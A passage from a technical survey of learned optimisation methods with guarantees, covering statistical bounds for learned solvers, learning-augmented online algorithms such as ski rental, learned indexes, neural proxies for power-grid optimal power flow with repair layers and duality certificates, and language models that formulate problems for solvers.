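of the best value, where x₀ is the starting point and x* a solution. The formula also explains why a learned starting point can help. If a network predicts a point half as far from the solution, the bound falls to a quarter. No safeguard is needed for convergence, because gradient descent converges from any starting point. A poor prediction only makes the solver start further away.

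Worst-case bounds are often far from typical performance, because they must cover the hardest problem in the class even if it almost never occurs. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (Sambharya and Stellato, 2024) instead bounds how often a method fails to solve problems from one source within a fixed number of steps. If a classical method solves all of 1,000 problems drawn at random from that source within 20 steps, its true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a method that failed 0.3% of the time would solve all 1,000 only about 5% of the time.

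A learned method needs a correction because it may have adapted to the problems used to measure it. The PAC-Bayes approach treats the network's weights as random, with one distribution chosen before training and another after it. The correction grows with K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. In one form of the bound that Sucker and Ochs use, with N training problems and an observed failure rate r, the true failure rate is at most

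(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − e^(−1)), with B = r + (K + ln(1/ε))/N,

with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 problems, 2% failures, 95% confidence and K = 5, the limit is 4.4%. If training moves the weights much further, to K = 50, the limit rises to 11% even though the observed failure rate is the same.

Sambharya and Stellato trained networks to minimise a bound of this type directly. The guaranteed performance of the learned methods was better than the measured performance of the same methods without learning. Their statistical bounds for classical methods were much tighter than worst-case bounds in tasks such as deblurring images and controlling a quadcopter.

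Convergence is harder to estimate because nobody can observe an infinite run. Sucker and Ochs therefore measure how often a run satisfies conditions that imply convergence, and they bound how often runs fail to meet them. In their experiments, a learned method beat its classical baseline on quadratic problems and in training a small neural network, and it converged with high probability without a safeguard.

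*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) points out that a method with a good statistical guarantee can still perform arbitrarily badly on a single problem. These guarantees also assume that problems are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is often unrealistic in control, where each problem depends on the last. A quadcopter in a strong gust may have to solve a hundred similar problems in a row, and if the learned method fails on the first, it will probably fail on many of the others.

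## Learned advice with a worst-case bound

A safeguarded solver can test a learned step and take the classical step instead if the test fails. But many decisions cannot be undone. A company that reserves a cloud server for a year is committed even if demand falls a month later. Algorithms with predictions, also called learning-augmented algorithms, are hybrid designs for such decisions. A learned model supplies a forecast, and a classical algorithm decides how far to follow it, with a proven limit on the loss however wrong the forecast is.

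### Renting or buying

The standard example is ski rental. A skier who does not know how many days the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, here 100. A skier who knew the length would rent throughout a season shorter than 100 days and buy on the first day of a longer one, paying the smaller of 100 and the number of days. The competitive ratio of a rule for when to buy is the largest ratio, over all season lengths, of the rule's cost to this best possible cost.

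Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The skier then pays at most 199 when the best choice in hindsight would have cost 100, a ratio of 1.99. Engineers face the same choice when they decide how long to keep an idle chip powered before shutting it down.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, add a learned forecast of the season's length and judge a rule by two numbers. Consistency is its competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is its worst competitive ratio however wrong the forecast is. A skier who trusts the forecast blindly buys on day 1 if it is at least 100 days and otherwise never buys. This rule has the best possible consistency, 1, but no finite robustness. If the forecast is 20 days and the skier skis for 1,000, renting costs 1,000 instead of the 100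 for buying on day 1, and the cost rises with every further day.

Their own rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys at the start of day λb, and otherwise at the start of day b/λ, both rounded up. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200.

| Forecast | Season | Cost with the rule | Best cost | Ratio |
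|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | Ends on day 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The general bounds come from the same four cases. With a long forecast, the skier pays λb − 1 in rent and then b for the skis. If the forecast is right, the best cost is b, so the ratio is below (b + λb)/b = 1 + λ. If it is wrong, the ratio is highest when the season ends on the day of the purchase. The best cost is then λb, so the ratio is below (b + λb)/(λb) = 1 + 1/λ. With a short forecast, the rule is optimal if the forecast is right. If the season instead reaches day b/λ, the skier pays almost b + b/λ and the best cost is b, so the ratio is again below 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, consistency is 1.1 and robustness is 11. At λ = 1, both are 2, and the forecast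 no longer affects the purchase day.

Most forecasts are neither exact nor absurd. If the forecast is wrong by η days, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is also at most

1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × best cost).

For a forecast of 120 days, a season of 90 days and λ = 0.5, this limit is 2.17, and the skier's actual ratio is 149/90, or 1.66.

They also simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days with random forecast errors. At λ = 0.5, the rule had a lower average ratio than the best randomised rule without a forecast, even when the errors had a standard deviation of nearly 200 days. Three quarters of these seasons were long enough to justify buying, which probably favoured a rule that often buys early.

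The same approach works for a processor that must run jobs of unknown length. Without forecasts, the best method is to give all unfinished jobs equal time, which has a ratio of 2. Running the job with the shortest forecast first is optimal if the forecasts are right, but its ratio has no limit if they are wrong. Kumar and colleagues run both methods at once, each with half the processor's time, which gives a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 4. In a simulation with 50 jobs, the combination did no worse than equal sharing even when the forecasts were very poor.

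### Why more consistency costs robustness

No deterministic ski-rental rule can escape the exchange between the two numbers. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof. Suppose the forecast is 200 days, and the skier must stay within 10% of the best cost if it is right. Buying on day t costs 100 + t − 1 against a best cost of 100, so t can be at most 11. But the season may end on the day of the purchase. A skier who buys on day 11 has then paid 110 for 11 days, a ratio of 10, and buying earlier makes the ratio worse. In general, a rule with consistency 1 + λ has a robustness of at least

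1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows.

The proof needs only two seasons that look identical until the skier has to decide, with the forecast right in one of them. Similar arguments apply to other problems. *Vertex cover* means choosing points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves its lower bounds on a network with one centre and many outer points, where choosing outer points one by one is like renting and choosing the centre is like buying. In *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) study a player who raises a bid until it passes an unknown threshold and pays for every bid. They find the exact trade-off for randomised strategies with a robustness of 2.885 or more.

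The loss can be much smaller where mistakes are repairable, as when a cache removes the wrong page and fetches it again, than for the skier, who cannot return the skis. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes a caching method that matches the best possible result when its forecasts are right and still has finite robustness. For a cache of 100 pages, its robustness is 12.4, compared with 5.2 for the best randomised method without forecasts.

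Even in ski rental, the trade-off does not apply to every forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) points out that when the forecast is short, buying on day 100 costs the same as waiting until day 200 if the forecast is right, and lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. The older rule can also be needlessly risky when the forecast is only just above 100 days. With a forecast of 105 days and λ = 0.1, it buys on day 10, which costs 109 if the forecast is right and gives a ratio of 10.9 if the season ends that day. A skier who waits until day 106 pays 105 if the forecast is right, and at worst pays 205 when the lowest possible cost is 100. The paper gives a rule that makes such comparisons for each forecast. On recorded data from power management, the rule improved on earlier methods for most kinds of forecast.

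A designer can also set the robustness first. If the skier may buy at any moment, *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives the condition for a robustness of r: the purchase must fall between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). For r = 3 and b = 100, the window runs from day 50 to day 200, and the forecast can be used to choose any day inside it. Like the cap on a residual correction, the window limits the harm a bad network can cause, but it depends only on r and the two prices and needs no model of the seasons.

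Randomised rules give a better trade-off between consistency and robustness. With λ = ln(3/2), about 0.41, the randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues has a robustness of roughly 3, like the deterministic rule at λ = 0.5, but a consistency of 1.22 instead of 1.5. These figures are averages over the rule's random choices. If the forecast is for a long season but the season lasts one day, the skier buys on day 1 in about 2% of runs and pays 100 instead of 1, though the average cost is only about 3. Someone who makes thousands of small decisions can accept this, but a company that makes one large decision may prefer the deterministic rule.

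### Buying energy under a peak charge

In some problems, the trade-off required for consistency worsens as uncertainty grows. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who needs a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and sees one price at a time. As in many commercial tariffs, the buyer pays for the energy plus a charge proportional to the largest single purchase. Buying everything at the cheapest moment creates a high peak, which later purchases cannot lower.

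Let all prices lie between L and U, let T be the number of periods, and let C be the charge for buying everything in one period. Any buyer pays at least L + C/T, so the size of the possible mistake depends on

κ = U/(L + C/T).

Without forecasts, the team's algorithm has a competitive ratio of at most 2√κ, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a forecast of the best purchases, any algorithm with consistency 1 + ε has a robustness of at least κ/(12(1 + ε)). At κ = 10,000, the algorithm without forecasts has a ratio of at most 200, while an algorithm with near-perfect consistency has a robustness of at least about 833. At κ = 40,000, these bounds are 400 and about 3,333.

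The proof compares two futures that begin the same way. In a simplified version, following the forecast means buying everything in the first half of the day, which costs 50, including the peak charge. If the price then rises to 100, the forecast was right, and a buyer who must stay within 10% of the best cost can leave at most a tenth of the purchase until later. If the price instead falls almost to zero, waiting would have cost, say, 1 in total, but the buyer has already spent at least 45.

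Averaging the forecast's purchases with those of the robust algorithm does worse than necessary, because the buyer always takes on a share of the forecast's peak, however bad the forecast. The team's method caps each purchase instead. For consistency targets of 2 or more, it also follows the forecast only while the cost of doing so stays within a budget. Its robustness matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

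The team tested these methods on recorded prices from four US grids, using 1,000 samples of 96 quarter-hours from each. They derived the forecasts from day-ahead prices, which were a very good guide, and the methods that used them came within about 20% of the lowest possible cost on average. Buying the same amount in every period, which needs neither a forecast nor a price threshold, beat the team's worst-case algorithm on average, so a worst-case guarantee can raise costs on ordinary days. When the team mixed in deliberately bad advice, the cost of following it blindly rose in proportion to the amount of bad advice, while the cost of the budgeted method rose more slowly.

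In these tests κ was 192, for which the theorem implies a robustness of 16 or worse. The algorithm without forecasts guarantees 28, so the theorem does not prove that trusting the forecast weakens the worst-case guarantee. It becomes informative when the price range is much wider.

### Forecasts that never overestimate

In the prophet inequality problem, a seller receives offers one at a time, knows the probability distribution of each, and must accept or reject each one immediately. The ratio is now the seller's average result divided by the average best offer, so higher is better. Without a forecast, the seller can guarantee 1/2, for example by accepting the first offer above half the average best offer, and no rule can guarantee more.

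In *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026) give a seller a forecast of the best offer. They prove that if the forecast can overestimate without limit, consistency and robustness can sum to at most 1. A seller who gets 90% of the best value when the forecast is correct is therefore guaranteed no more than 10% when it is wrong.

In one example, a seller's first offer is always 1, and the second is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise worthless. The average best offer is about 2, and each offer contributes about half of that. A seller who trusts correct forecasts rejects the 1 only when the 1,000 is coming, and so gets the full value. With reversed forecasts, the same seller accepts the 1 just before the 1,000 arrives and rejects it when nothing follows, and so gets almost nothing. A seller who ignores the forecast and always takes the 1 gets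 about half the value in both cases. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between these two strategies gets about three quarters with correct forecasts and one quarter with reversed ones. For all three sellers, the shares from correct and reversed forecasts sum to about 1.

If the forecast never exceeds the true best offer, however, one rule achieves a robustness of 1/2 and a consistency of 3/4, and no rule with a robustness of 1/2 can have a higher consistency. Under this rule, the seller accepts the first offer that reaches both the forecast and a threshold calculated from the distributions. Raising the threshold to the forecast never rules out the best offer, because the best offer is at least that high.

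The guarantee now applies only if the learned model never overestimates. If the model overestimates by at most a known factor, the seller can divide the forecast by that factor and keep a slightly weaker guarantee.

### Learned indexes

In a database lookup, the classical layer can correct a wrong prediction exactly and with little computation. An index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. Binary search halves the remaining range with each comparison and needs about 20 comparisons for a million keys. A learned index uses a model to predict the position. When the software builds the index, it compares the prediction with the true position of every stored key and records the largest error. If this error is 64 positions, binary search has to cover only the 129 positions around the prediction, which takes at most 8 comparisons. The answer is always correct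 because no stored key can lie outside that range.

One such design, the PGM-index, divides the list into segments and fits a straight line to each, with an error no larger than a chosen tolerance. Zhao and colleagues give a worst-case bound of n/(2ε) segments for n keys with tolerance ε. A million keys with a tolerance of 64 would therefore need at most about 7,800 segments. Finding the right one by binary search would take 13 comparisons, so the total of 21 would be no better than searching the whole list. The index saves time on regular data, which a few segments can describe.

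The stored error holds only for the keys that the software measured, and new keys shift the positions of old ones, so it is not a robustness guarantee like the ski-rental bounds. The PGM-index has an updatable version with proven performance bounds. ALEX, another learned index, leaves gaps for new keys and adjusts its models, but the evidence for its speed is empirical. If no valid error bound is available, the software can search the whole list and lose only the time the learned index would have saved.

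A learned Bloom filter uses a similar correction. An ordinary Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that sometimes reports an absent key as present but never misses a key in the set. The learned version uses a classifier, plus a small ordinary filter that stores the keys the classifier would miss. It also never misses a key, but its rate of false reports depends on which keys people look up.

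### What the ratios leave out

A competitive ratio compares costs, so it applies only when the algorithm can always complete its task. The skier can always rent for another day, and the electricity buyer can buy everything in the last period. A physical limit can make the task impossible to complete. Suppose a bus depot needs ten hours of charging at full power before morning, and the advice based on a forecast is to wait for the last six hours, when electricity is cheapest. If the depot waits, it cannot fill the batteries in time, so a competitive ratio cannot describe the result.

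Such a system needs a separate check that keeps enough time in reserve, much as a safety filter keeps enough braking distance. Bibbens and colleagues build one into their algorithm, which makes a compulsory purchase whenever the remaining need would otherwise be more than its own cap lets it buy before the deadline.

The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of a loss. A robustness of 3 may be harmless for a skier but ruinous for a company whose best cost is 10 million. If the loss is an injury or a destroyed machine, there may be no acceptable multiple of the best cost. The designer also sets λ before anyone knows the forecast error. A model that fails for a whole winter can cause a loss near the limit at every decision, and whether good forecasts make up for this depends on how often such failures occur.

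The usual bounds treat the forecast as free. If each forecast costs 5, a skier whose season lasts one day pays 6 instead of 1, and that ratio of 6 is twice the promised robustness of 3. Zhao and colleagues propose adding the price of each forecast to the algorithm's cost, and some studies of caching already limit the number of forecasts.

Decisions can also change the data used for later forecasts. A lender that rejects every applicant with a low score never learns which of them would have repaid, so it cannot measure its forecast error for those applicants.

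Limiting a learned system to a few choices does not guarantee a worst-case ratio either. Bao, which chooses among sets of database hints, can pick only plans that the existing optimiser produces, but Zhao and colleagues note that this restriction does not by itself bound its loss.

The ratios of two components also don't determine the ratio of the system they form. Suppose one algorithm decides how many servers to rent and another schedules jobs on them. The scheduler's guarantee compares its schedule with the best one possible on the rented servers, but if the first algorithm rented too few, even the best schedule finishes late.

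## Learned solvers whose answers must be repaired

Most combinations of settings on a power grid are physically impossible or would overload equipment, so a neural network that replaces the solver rarely satisfies every constraint exactly, and a classical step has to repair its answer. Researchers call such a network an optimisation proxy.

### The optimal power flow problem

A grid consists of buses, the points where generators, customers and lines connect. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the limits of the equipment. For alternating current (AC), the problem is to minimise the total cost Σᵢ cᵢ(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the power generated at bus i, subject to two equations at every bus:

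pᵢ − dᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

qᵢ − eᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the demand, and qᵢ and eᵢ are the generated and consumed reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment and affects the voltage. Vᵢ is the voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines. Each generator's output, each voltage and the flow on each line must also stay within limits.

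Operators mostly solve a linear approximation called the DC model, which ignores losses, reactive power and voltage differences. The real grid cannot deliver a DC solution as computed, so operators adjust it before using it (Johnson and Shin, 2026, *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*).

US operators solve a version of the DC model, economic dispatch, every five minutes. A conventional solver is fast enough for that, but not for estimating risk. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) gives the example of an operator who wants to know what could go wrong over the next 24 hours. The operator needs thousands of scenarios, each containing 288 dispatch problems. A conventional solver takes about 15 minutes per scenario, while a proxy takes about 5 seconds.

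Small errors in a learned solver's answer matter because the physics can amplify them. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a power line with so little resistance to current that a voltage error of 1% of the nominal value becomes a current error of 50 times the reference current. Errors also distort risk estimates. In Van Hentenryck's comparison, proxies that could not guarantee that supply matched demand repeatedly predicted shortages that the exact solver did not find.

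### Computing the rest from the physics

In one repair, the neural network predicts only what operators control, which is the power and voltage at each generator. A power flow solver then calculates the remaining voltages, the angles, the reactive power and the line flows from the two power flow equations. Solving these equations is much faster than optimising.

If the solver converges, supply and demand balance at every bus, but the other limits may still be violated. For example, a generator may have to produce more reactive power than it can. After this step, DC3, a method from 2021, makes a fixed number of small corrections that reduce the remaining violations but are not guaranteed to remove them.

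The solver may also fail to converge. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, found that DC3 worked well on a 118-bus grid, with costs 0.11% above the conventional solver's. On a 9,241-bus grid, the untrained network proposed settings for which the power flow solver found no solution, and training failed.

### Constraints in the last layer

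In the DC model, the network's last layer can do the repair. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and the network assigns 50 to a generator with a limit of 80 and 40 to one with a limit of 60. The total is 10 short, and the generators have 50 of spare capacity between them. The layer moves each generator 10/50, or 20%, of the way to its limit, which gives 56 and 44. The total is then 100 and neither generator exceeds its limit. If the total is too high, the layer moves the generators towards their minimum output in the same way.

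Van Hentenryck describes a proxy with this layer and a similar one for reserve capacity. Together, the two layers find a feasible dispatch whenever one exists. The line limits need no repair because US operators treat them as soft constraints with a high penalty. The table compares the average excess cost over the optimum in economic dispatch, counting violations at realistic penalty prices. The last column shows how long Gurobi, a conventional solver, takes to solve one problem.

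| Buses | No repair | DC3 | Repair layers | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 64.7% | 2.6% | 0.68% | 0.06 s |
| 9,241 | 44.7% | 0.9% | 0.29% | 1.0 s |
| 30,000 | 93.9% | 0.7% | 0.33% | 4.7 s |

The proxy with repair layers produced answers to 256 problems at once in 6 to 12 milliseconds. Training took under an hour and required no solved examples, because the training loss was the cost of the repaired dispatch. On the largest grid, DC3 balanced supply and demand in 62% of the test problems, while the unrepaired network did so in none.

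Scaling generators works because the constraints are so simple. For other convex constraints, a layer can project the network's answer onto the feasible set, much as a safety filter chooses the nearest allowed action. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, one for the equations and one for the upper and lower limits. Its layer alternates between projections onto the two sets and converges to the nearest feasible point. After a finite number of rounds, the answer satisfies the equations exactly and the limits approximately, and the designer can make the remaining violation as small as needed by running more rounds.

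The tests used standard problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. Grontas and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the answer's largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Πnet solved the vast majority, while DC3 missed both thresholds by a wide margin on the larger problems. Grontas and colleagues recommend training with the layer in place, because adding it after training can make the answers worse, as it did with safety filters.

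Some layers work only if the feasible set never changes. RAYEN, for instance, pulls an infeasible answer back along a straight line towards a fixed interior point. Πnet can handle a changing set, such as that of a power grid, which changes whenever demand does. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand less well how far such layers leave the answer from the true optimum, particularly when they change the network's output a lot.

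### Why the AC equations resist projection

These guarantees depend on convexity, which means that every point between two feasible points is also feasible. The AC equations multiply voltages together, which breaks this condition. For example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both satisfy the similar but simpler equation vw = 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck proved in 2016 that deciding whether an AC problem has any feasible point is NP-hard even on a grid without loops, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

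A repair that reduces the violation step by step can get stuck at a point that still violates the constraints. Suppose the constraint is x³ − 3x + 3 = 0, whose only solution is near −2.1. A method that starts at x = 2 and moves in small steps stops at x = 1, where the left side is 1 and any small move makes the violation larger. *HardNet++* (2026) proves that its repair layer for nonlinear constraints approaches the feasible set, but assumes that there are no such points. The proof also covers only the limit of many steps, so an answer after a fixed number of steps can still violate a constraint.

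The remaining way to repair a prediction is to use it as the starting point for a conventional solver. The solver's usual guarantee still holds, because the solver stops only when it has checked every constraint. For the AC problem, if the solver converges, the answer is feasible and no small change improves it. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports speed-ups of 2 to 25 times from earlier work of this kind.

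### From the DC model to an AC solution

Chen and colleagues use the DC solution as a starting point for the AC problem. A conventional solver computes it, and a network predicts how much to change each generator's output and which voltages to set. During training, an optimiser searches near the network's prediction for a low-cost point that satisfies all the AC constraints, and the network learns to predict closer to that point. As in residual RL, the first corrections are close to zero, so training starts near the DC solution.

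They tested two repairs on the 9,241-bus grid, one that runs the optimiser again and one that runs only the power flow solver, which ignores the limits. The table also shows a version of DC3 that needed voltages from solved AC problems to start its training. The violation is the largest in each test problem, averaged over the problems, in units of 100 megawatts or megavars (the unit of reactive power).

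| Method | Time | Extra cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver (Ipopt) | 8 s | – | None |
| Network, then optimiser | 5 s | 0.07% | None |
| Network, then power flow | 0.2 s | 0.60% | 0.66 |
| DC3, then power flow | 0.2 s | 0.54% | 4.43 |

The full repair saves only three of the eight seconds, because it is itself an AC optimisation. The fast repair is 40 times as fast as Ipopt, but on average it requires at least one generator to produce about 66 megavars above or below its limits. Chen and colleagues emphasise the mean violation, which is only 0.0002, but this average includes thousands of quantities that are within their limits, so it barely reflects a large violation at a single generator. They recommend the fast version only where operators can tolerate some excess reactive power.

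### Worst cases that tests miss

Test problems may also miss the demand pattern that causes the worst violation. Giraud and colleagues therefore calculated bounds on the violation over all demands between 60% and 100% of the nominal level, and trained networks to reduce these bounds. They compared a power network, which predicts generator settings, with a voltage network, which predicts the voltage at every bus. The power network needs a power flow solver to calculate the rest, while the voltage network's predictions can be converted to all currents and power flows by simple multiplication.

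The verifier calculates the bounds in a similar way to the certificates for learned congestion control, which pass a range of inputs through a network layer by layer. It encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines. For a product xy with x and y both between 1 and 2, the lines place the result at x = y = 1.5 between 2 and 2.5 (the true value is 2.25). Narrowing both ranges to between 1.4 and 1.6 tightens the limits to 2.24 and 2.26. Training therefore reduces the bounds on voltages and currents before those on their product, power.

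After training, the team uses a slower, more exact verifier to try to prove that the violation never exceeds a given value. If the proof succeeds, the team lowers the value, and if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the team raises it. This gives an upper bound that holds for every demand in the range. The table shows how far the voltage network's predictions can exceed the voltage limits, as a fraction of nominal voltage. Each cell gives the worst case in 5,000 test problems, then the proven bound.

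| Buses | Ordinary training | Training with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00, 3.44 | 0.00, 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03, 1.32 | 0.02, 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13, 2.73 | 0.08, 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01, 53.0 | 0.05, 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues report that their training cut worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude. This reduction is in the proven bound. The worst violations in the test problems hardly changed, and on the largest grid they rose. Part of the improvement comes from networks that are easier to verify. For the largest grid, the bound on excess generator output fell from 3,820 units with ordinary training to 4.66 units, where a unit is normally 100 megawatts. The old bound is nearly 30 times the grid's total demand, but it doesn't describe a likely event, because it is only the best bound the verifier could prove in five minutes.

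The new bounds are still too large to rely on. A voltage 35% of nominal beyond its limit is a serious fault, and the bound on line overloads for the 793-bus grid is still 2.12, down from 38.3. The 57-bus grid is the only one with a proof that no line is ever overloaded. Narrowing the range of demands brought the power network's bounds almost to zero, but the voltage network's bounds stayed significant even for very narrow ranges. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp a generator's setting to its limit. But other generators then have to make up the difference, so the clamped answer needs another repair.

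The voltage network was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver. The power network was only 40 to 140 times as fast, because it spends most of its time in the power flow solver. However, the voltage network did not fully satisfy the power balance. Errors at different buses cancel out in the total, so on the 793-bus grid the version trained with bounds served 98.7% of active demand overall but on average only about 85% at individual buses. The version without bounds reached about 90%.

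### A certificate for the cost

A feasible answer may still cost far more than the optimum. Klamkin and colleagues note that proxies whose average cost is within 1% of the optimum can have costs more than 100% above it in the worst case. Duality makes it possible to detect these answers without solving the problem.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. Generator A costs 20 per megawatt-hour and can supply 60 megawatts, and generator B costs 50 and can supply 80. The cheapest dispatch takes 60 from A and 40 from B and costs 3,200 an hour. A network proposes 55 and 45, which costs 3,350. To judge this proposal, choose any price λ. For a generator with cost c, limit m and output p,

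cp ≥ λp − max(0, λ − c)m.

Adding this up over the generators shows that every dispatch that meets a demand D costs at least

λD − Σ max(0, λ − c)m.

At λ = 52, this lower bound is 5,200 − 32 × 60 − 2 × 80 = 3,120, so the proposal is at most 7.4% above the optimum. It is actually 4.7% above, which the bound would match at λ = 50. A poor price loosens the bound but never makes it false, so a second network can predict the price. More generally, for a linear problem that minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, any y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = c gives cᵀx = yᵀAx ≥ yᵀb for every feasible x.

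Klamkin and colleagues trained one network to propose the dispatch and another to propose the prices, using the gap between the bounds they give on the optimal cost as the training loss. If the gap is within a user-set tolerance, their system returns the learned dispatch, and otherwise it calls a conventional solver. This fallback is stricter than most in this field because the test bounds how far the dispatch's cost is from the optimum instead of estimating it.

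The timing test used a batch of 240,000 dispatch problems, equivalent to 10,000 scenarios of 24 hours each. On the grid of 9,241 buses, a conventional solver on 24 processors would take 711 seconds. The hybrid was 925 times as fast with a guaranteed gap of 1%, and more than 1,100 times as fast with a gap of 2%. The speed-up depends on how rarely the fallback runs. If a tenth of the solver's work remains, the hybrid can be at most ten times as fast. At a tolerance of 0.5%, one version was only 1.9 times as fast on a grid of 1,354 buses, so about half of the work still went to the solver. Training took 70 minutes on the largest grid, about as long as the conventional solver would take to solve six batches.

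The certificate covers the DC model, in which line limits can be exceeded at a penalty. A dispatch within 1% of the DC optimum still needs repair before the real grid can use it, and the certificate does not include the added cost of that repair. To certify an AC solution, one can relax the AC problem into a convex one, whose optimum is a lower bound on the true cost. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) trains networks to produce dual solutions for convex problems of this type. The certified gap can then never be smaller than the gap between the relaxation's optimum and the AC optimum.

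### Compared with running the solver

The case for a learned AC solver is weaker when an operator needs only one answer. Johnson and Shin cite a solver that runs on a graphics processor and solves an AC problem with 78,484 buses in about 16 seconds, compared with 390 seconds on an ordinary processor. The solver needs no training, satisfies all the constraints and runs well within a five-minute cycle. Giraud and colleagues measured their speed-ups against PYPOWER, a general-purpose Python package, so those speed-ups would probably be much smaller against a solver like this one.

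A repaired answer can also cost more than one found by solving the full problem directly. Johnson and Shin estimated the smallest adjustment that makes a DC solution feasible for the AC grid. On average, operators would have to change the output of generators that make up 15.6% of total capacity, and the repaired solution would cost 1.10% more than a direct AC solution. An AC solution computed to a looser tolerance needed changes to only 6.1% of capacity and cost 0.42% more. These adjustments are best cases, because real operators use rules of thumb. Johnson and Shin did not test learned proxies, but any proxy that imitates the DC model starts from the same error.

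Proxies do best when an operator needs thousands of similar answers and can accept the DC model, as in the risk estimates. Line outages are harder because they change the equations. Chen and colleagues remove the failed line from the DC model, so the DC solution given to the neural network already accounts for the outage. On the 9,241-bus grid, the average largest violation after the fast repair was 0.66 without an outage, 0.64 for randomly chosen outages and 0.68 for outages of the most heavily loaded lines. On the 118-bus grid, it rose from 0.01 to 0.06.

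But the test left out every outage for which the DC model had no optimal solution or the power flow equations were close to unsolvable. On the larger grid, this removed 11% of the random outages and 13% of the heavily loaded ones. The excluded outages are probably the ones that worry operators most, and a conventional solver might also struggle with them.

The duality certificate would remain valid after an outage if the operator computed it with the new grid's data, because the inequality holds for any prices. A network trained on the intact grid would probably propose worse answers, so the system would send more problems to the solver and run more slowly.

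An operator can also choose in advance a dispatch that would survive the loss of any single line or generator, but this is a much larger problem. On a grid of 6,515 buses, Van Hentenryck reports that a leading conventional algorithm took 9,561 seconds on average, far longer than the five minutes between dispatches. The learned version predicts only the normal dispatch. For each generator failure, a binary search then finds how far the remaining generators must raise their output, in fixed proportions and up to their limits, to meet demand again. The repair layer guarantees that supply matches demand in normal operation. After a failure, supply still matched demand in the experiments once training had finished, but this has not been proven to hold in general.

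## Language models that write problems for solvers and checkers

The repairs and certificates for power grids depend on someone having written down the right constraints. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text and code, can also write them. The solver's guarantees still hold, but only for the problem the model has written.

### From a description to an answer

The process has four steps:

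1. A person describes a decision in ordinary words and supplies the data.
2. The language model writes the variables, the constraints and the objective, along with a program that passes them to a solver.
3. The solver computes an optimal answer, or reports that no answer satisfies the constraints or that the objective can improve without limit.
4. If the program crashes or the solver finds no answer, the error message goes back to the model, which revises the program.

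Suppose a factory earns 30 on each unit of product A and 20 on each unit of product B. A unit of A takes 2 machine-hours, a unit of B takes 1, and the factory has 100 machine-hours. It can sell at most 40 of A and 50 of B, and a contract requires at least 10 of A. The language model should write "maximise 30a + 20b subject to 2a + b ≤ 100, 10 ≤ a ≤ 40 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 50". The best plan is 25 of A and 50 of B, which earns 1,750.

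In a related loop, the language model proposes the answer itself, such as a plan or a mathematical proof, and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the answer, the model receives an error message and tries again.

### Training on solver results

Solver results can also be used to train language models. Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems, using only each problem's description and its correct final value. The model wrote eight programs per problem. Each program earned a point if its result matched the known value and up to another point for correct formatting. Training then made the programs that scored above the average of their group of eight more likely.

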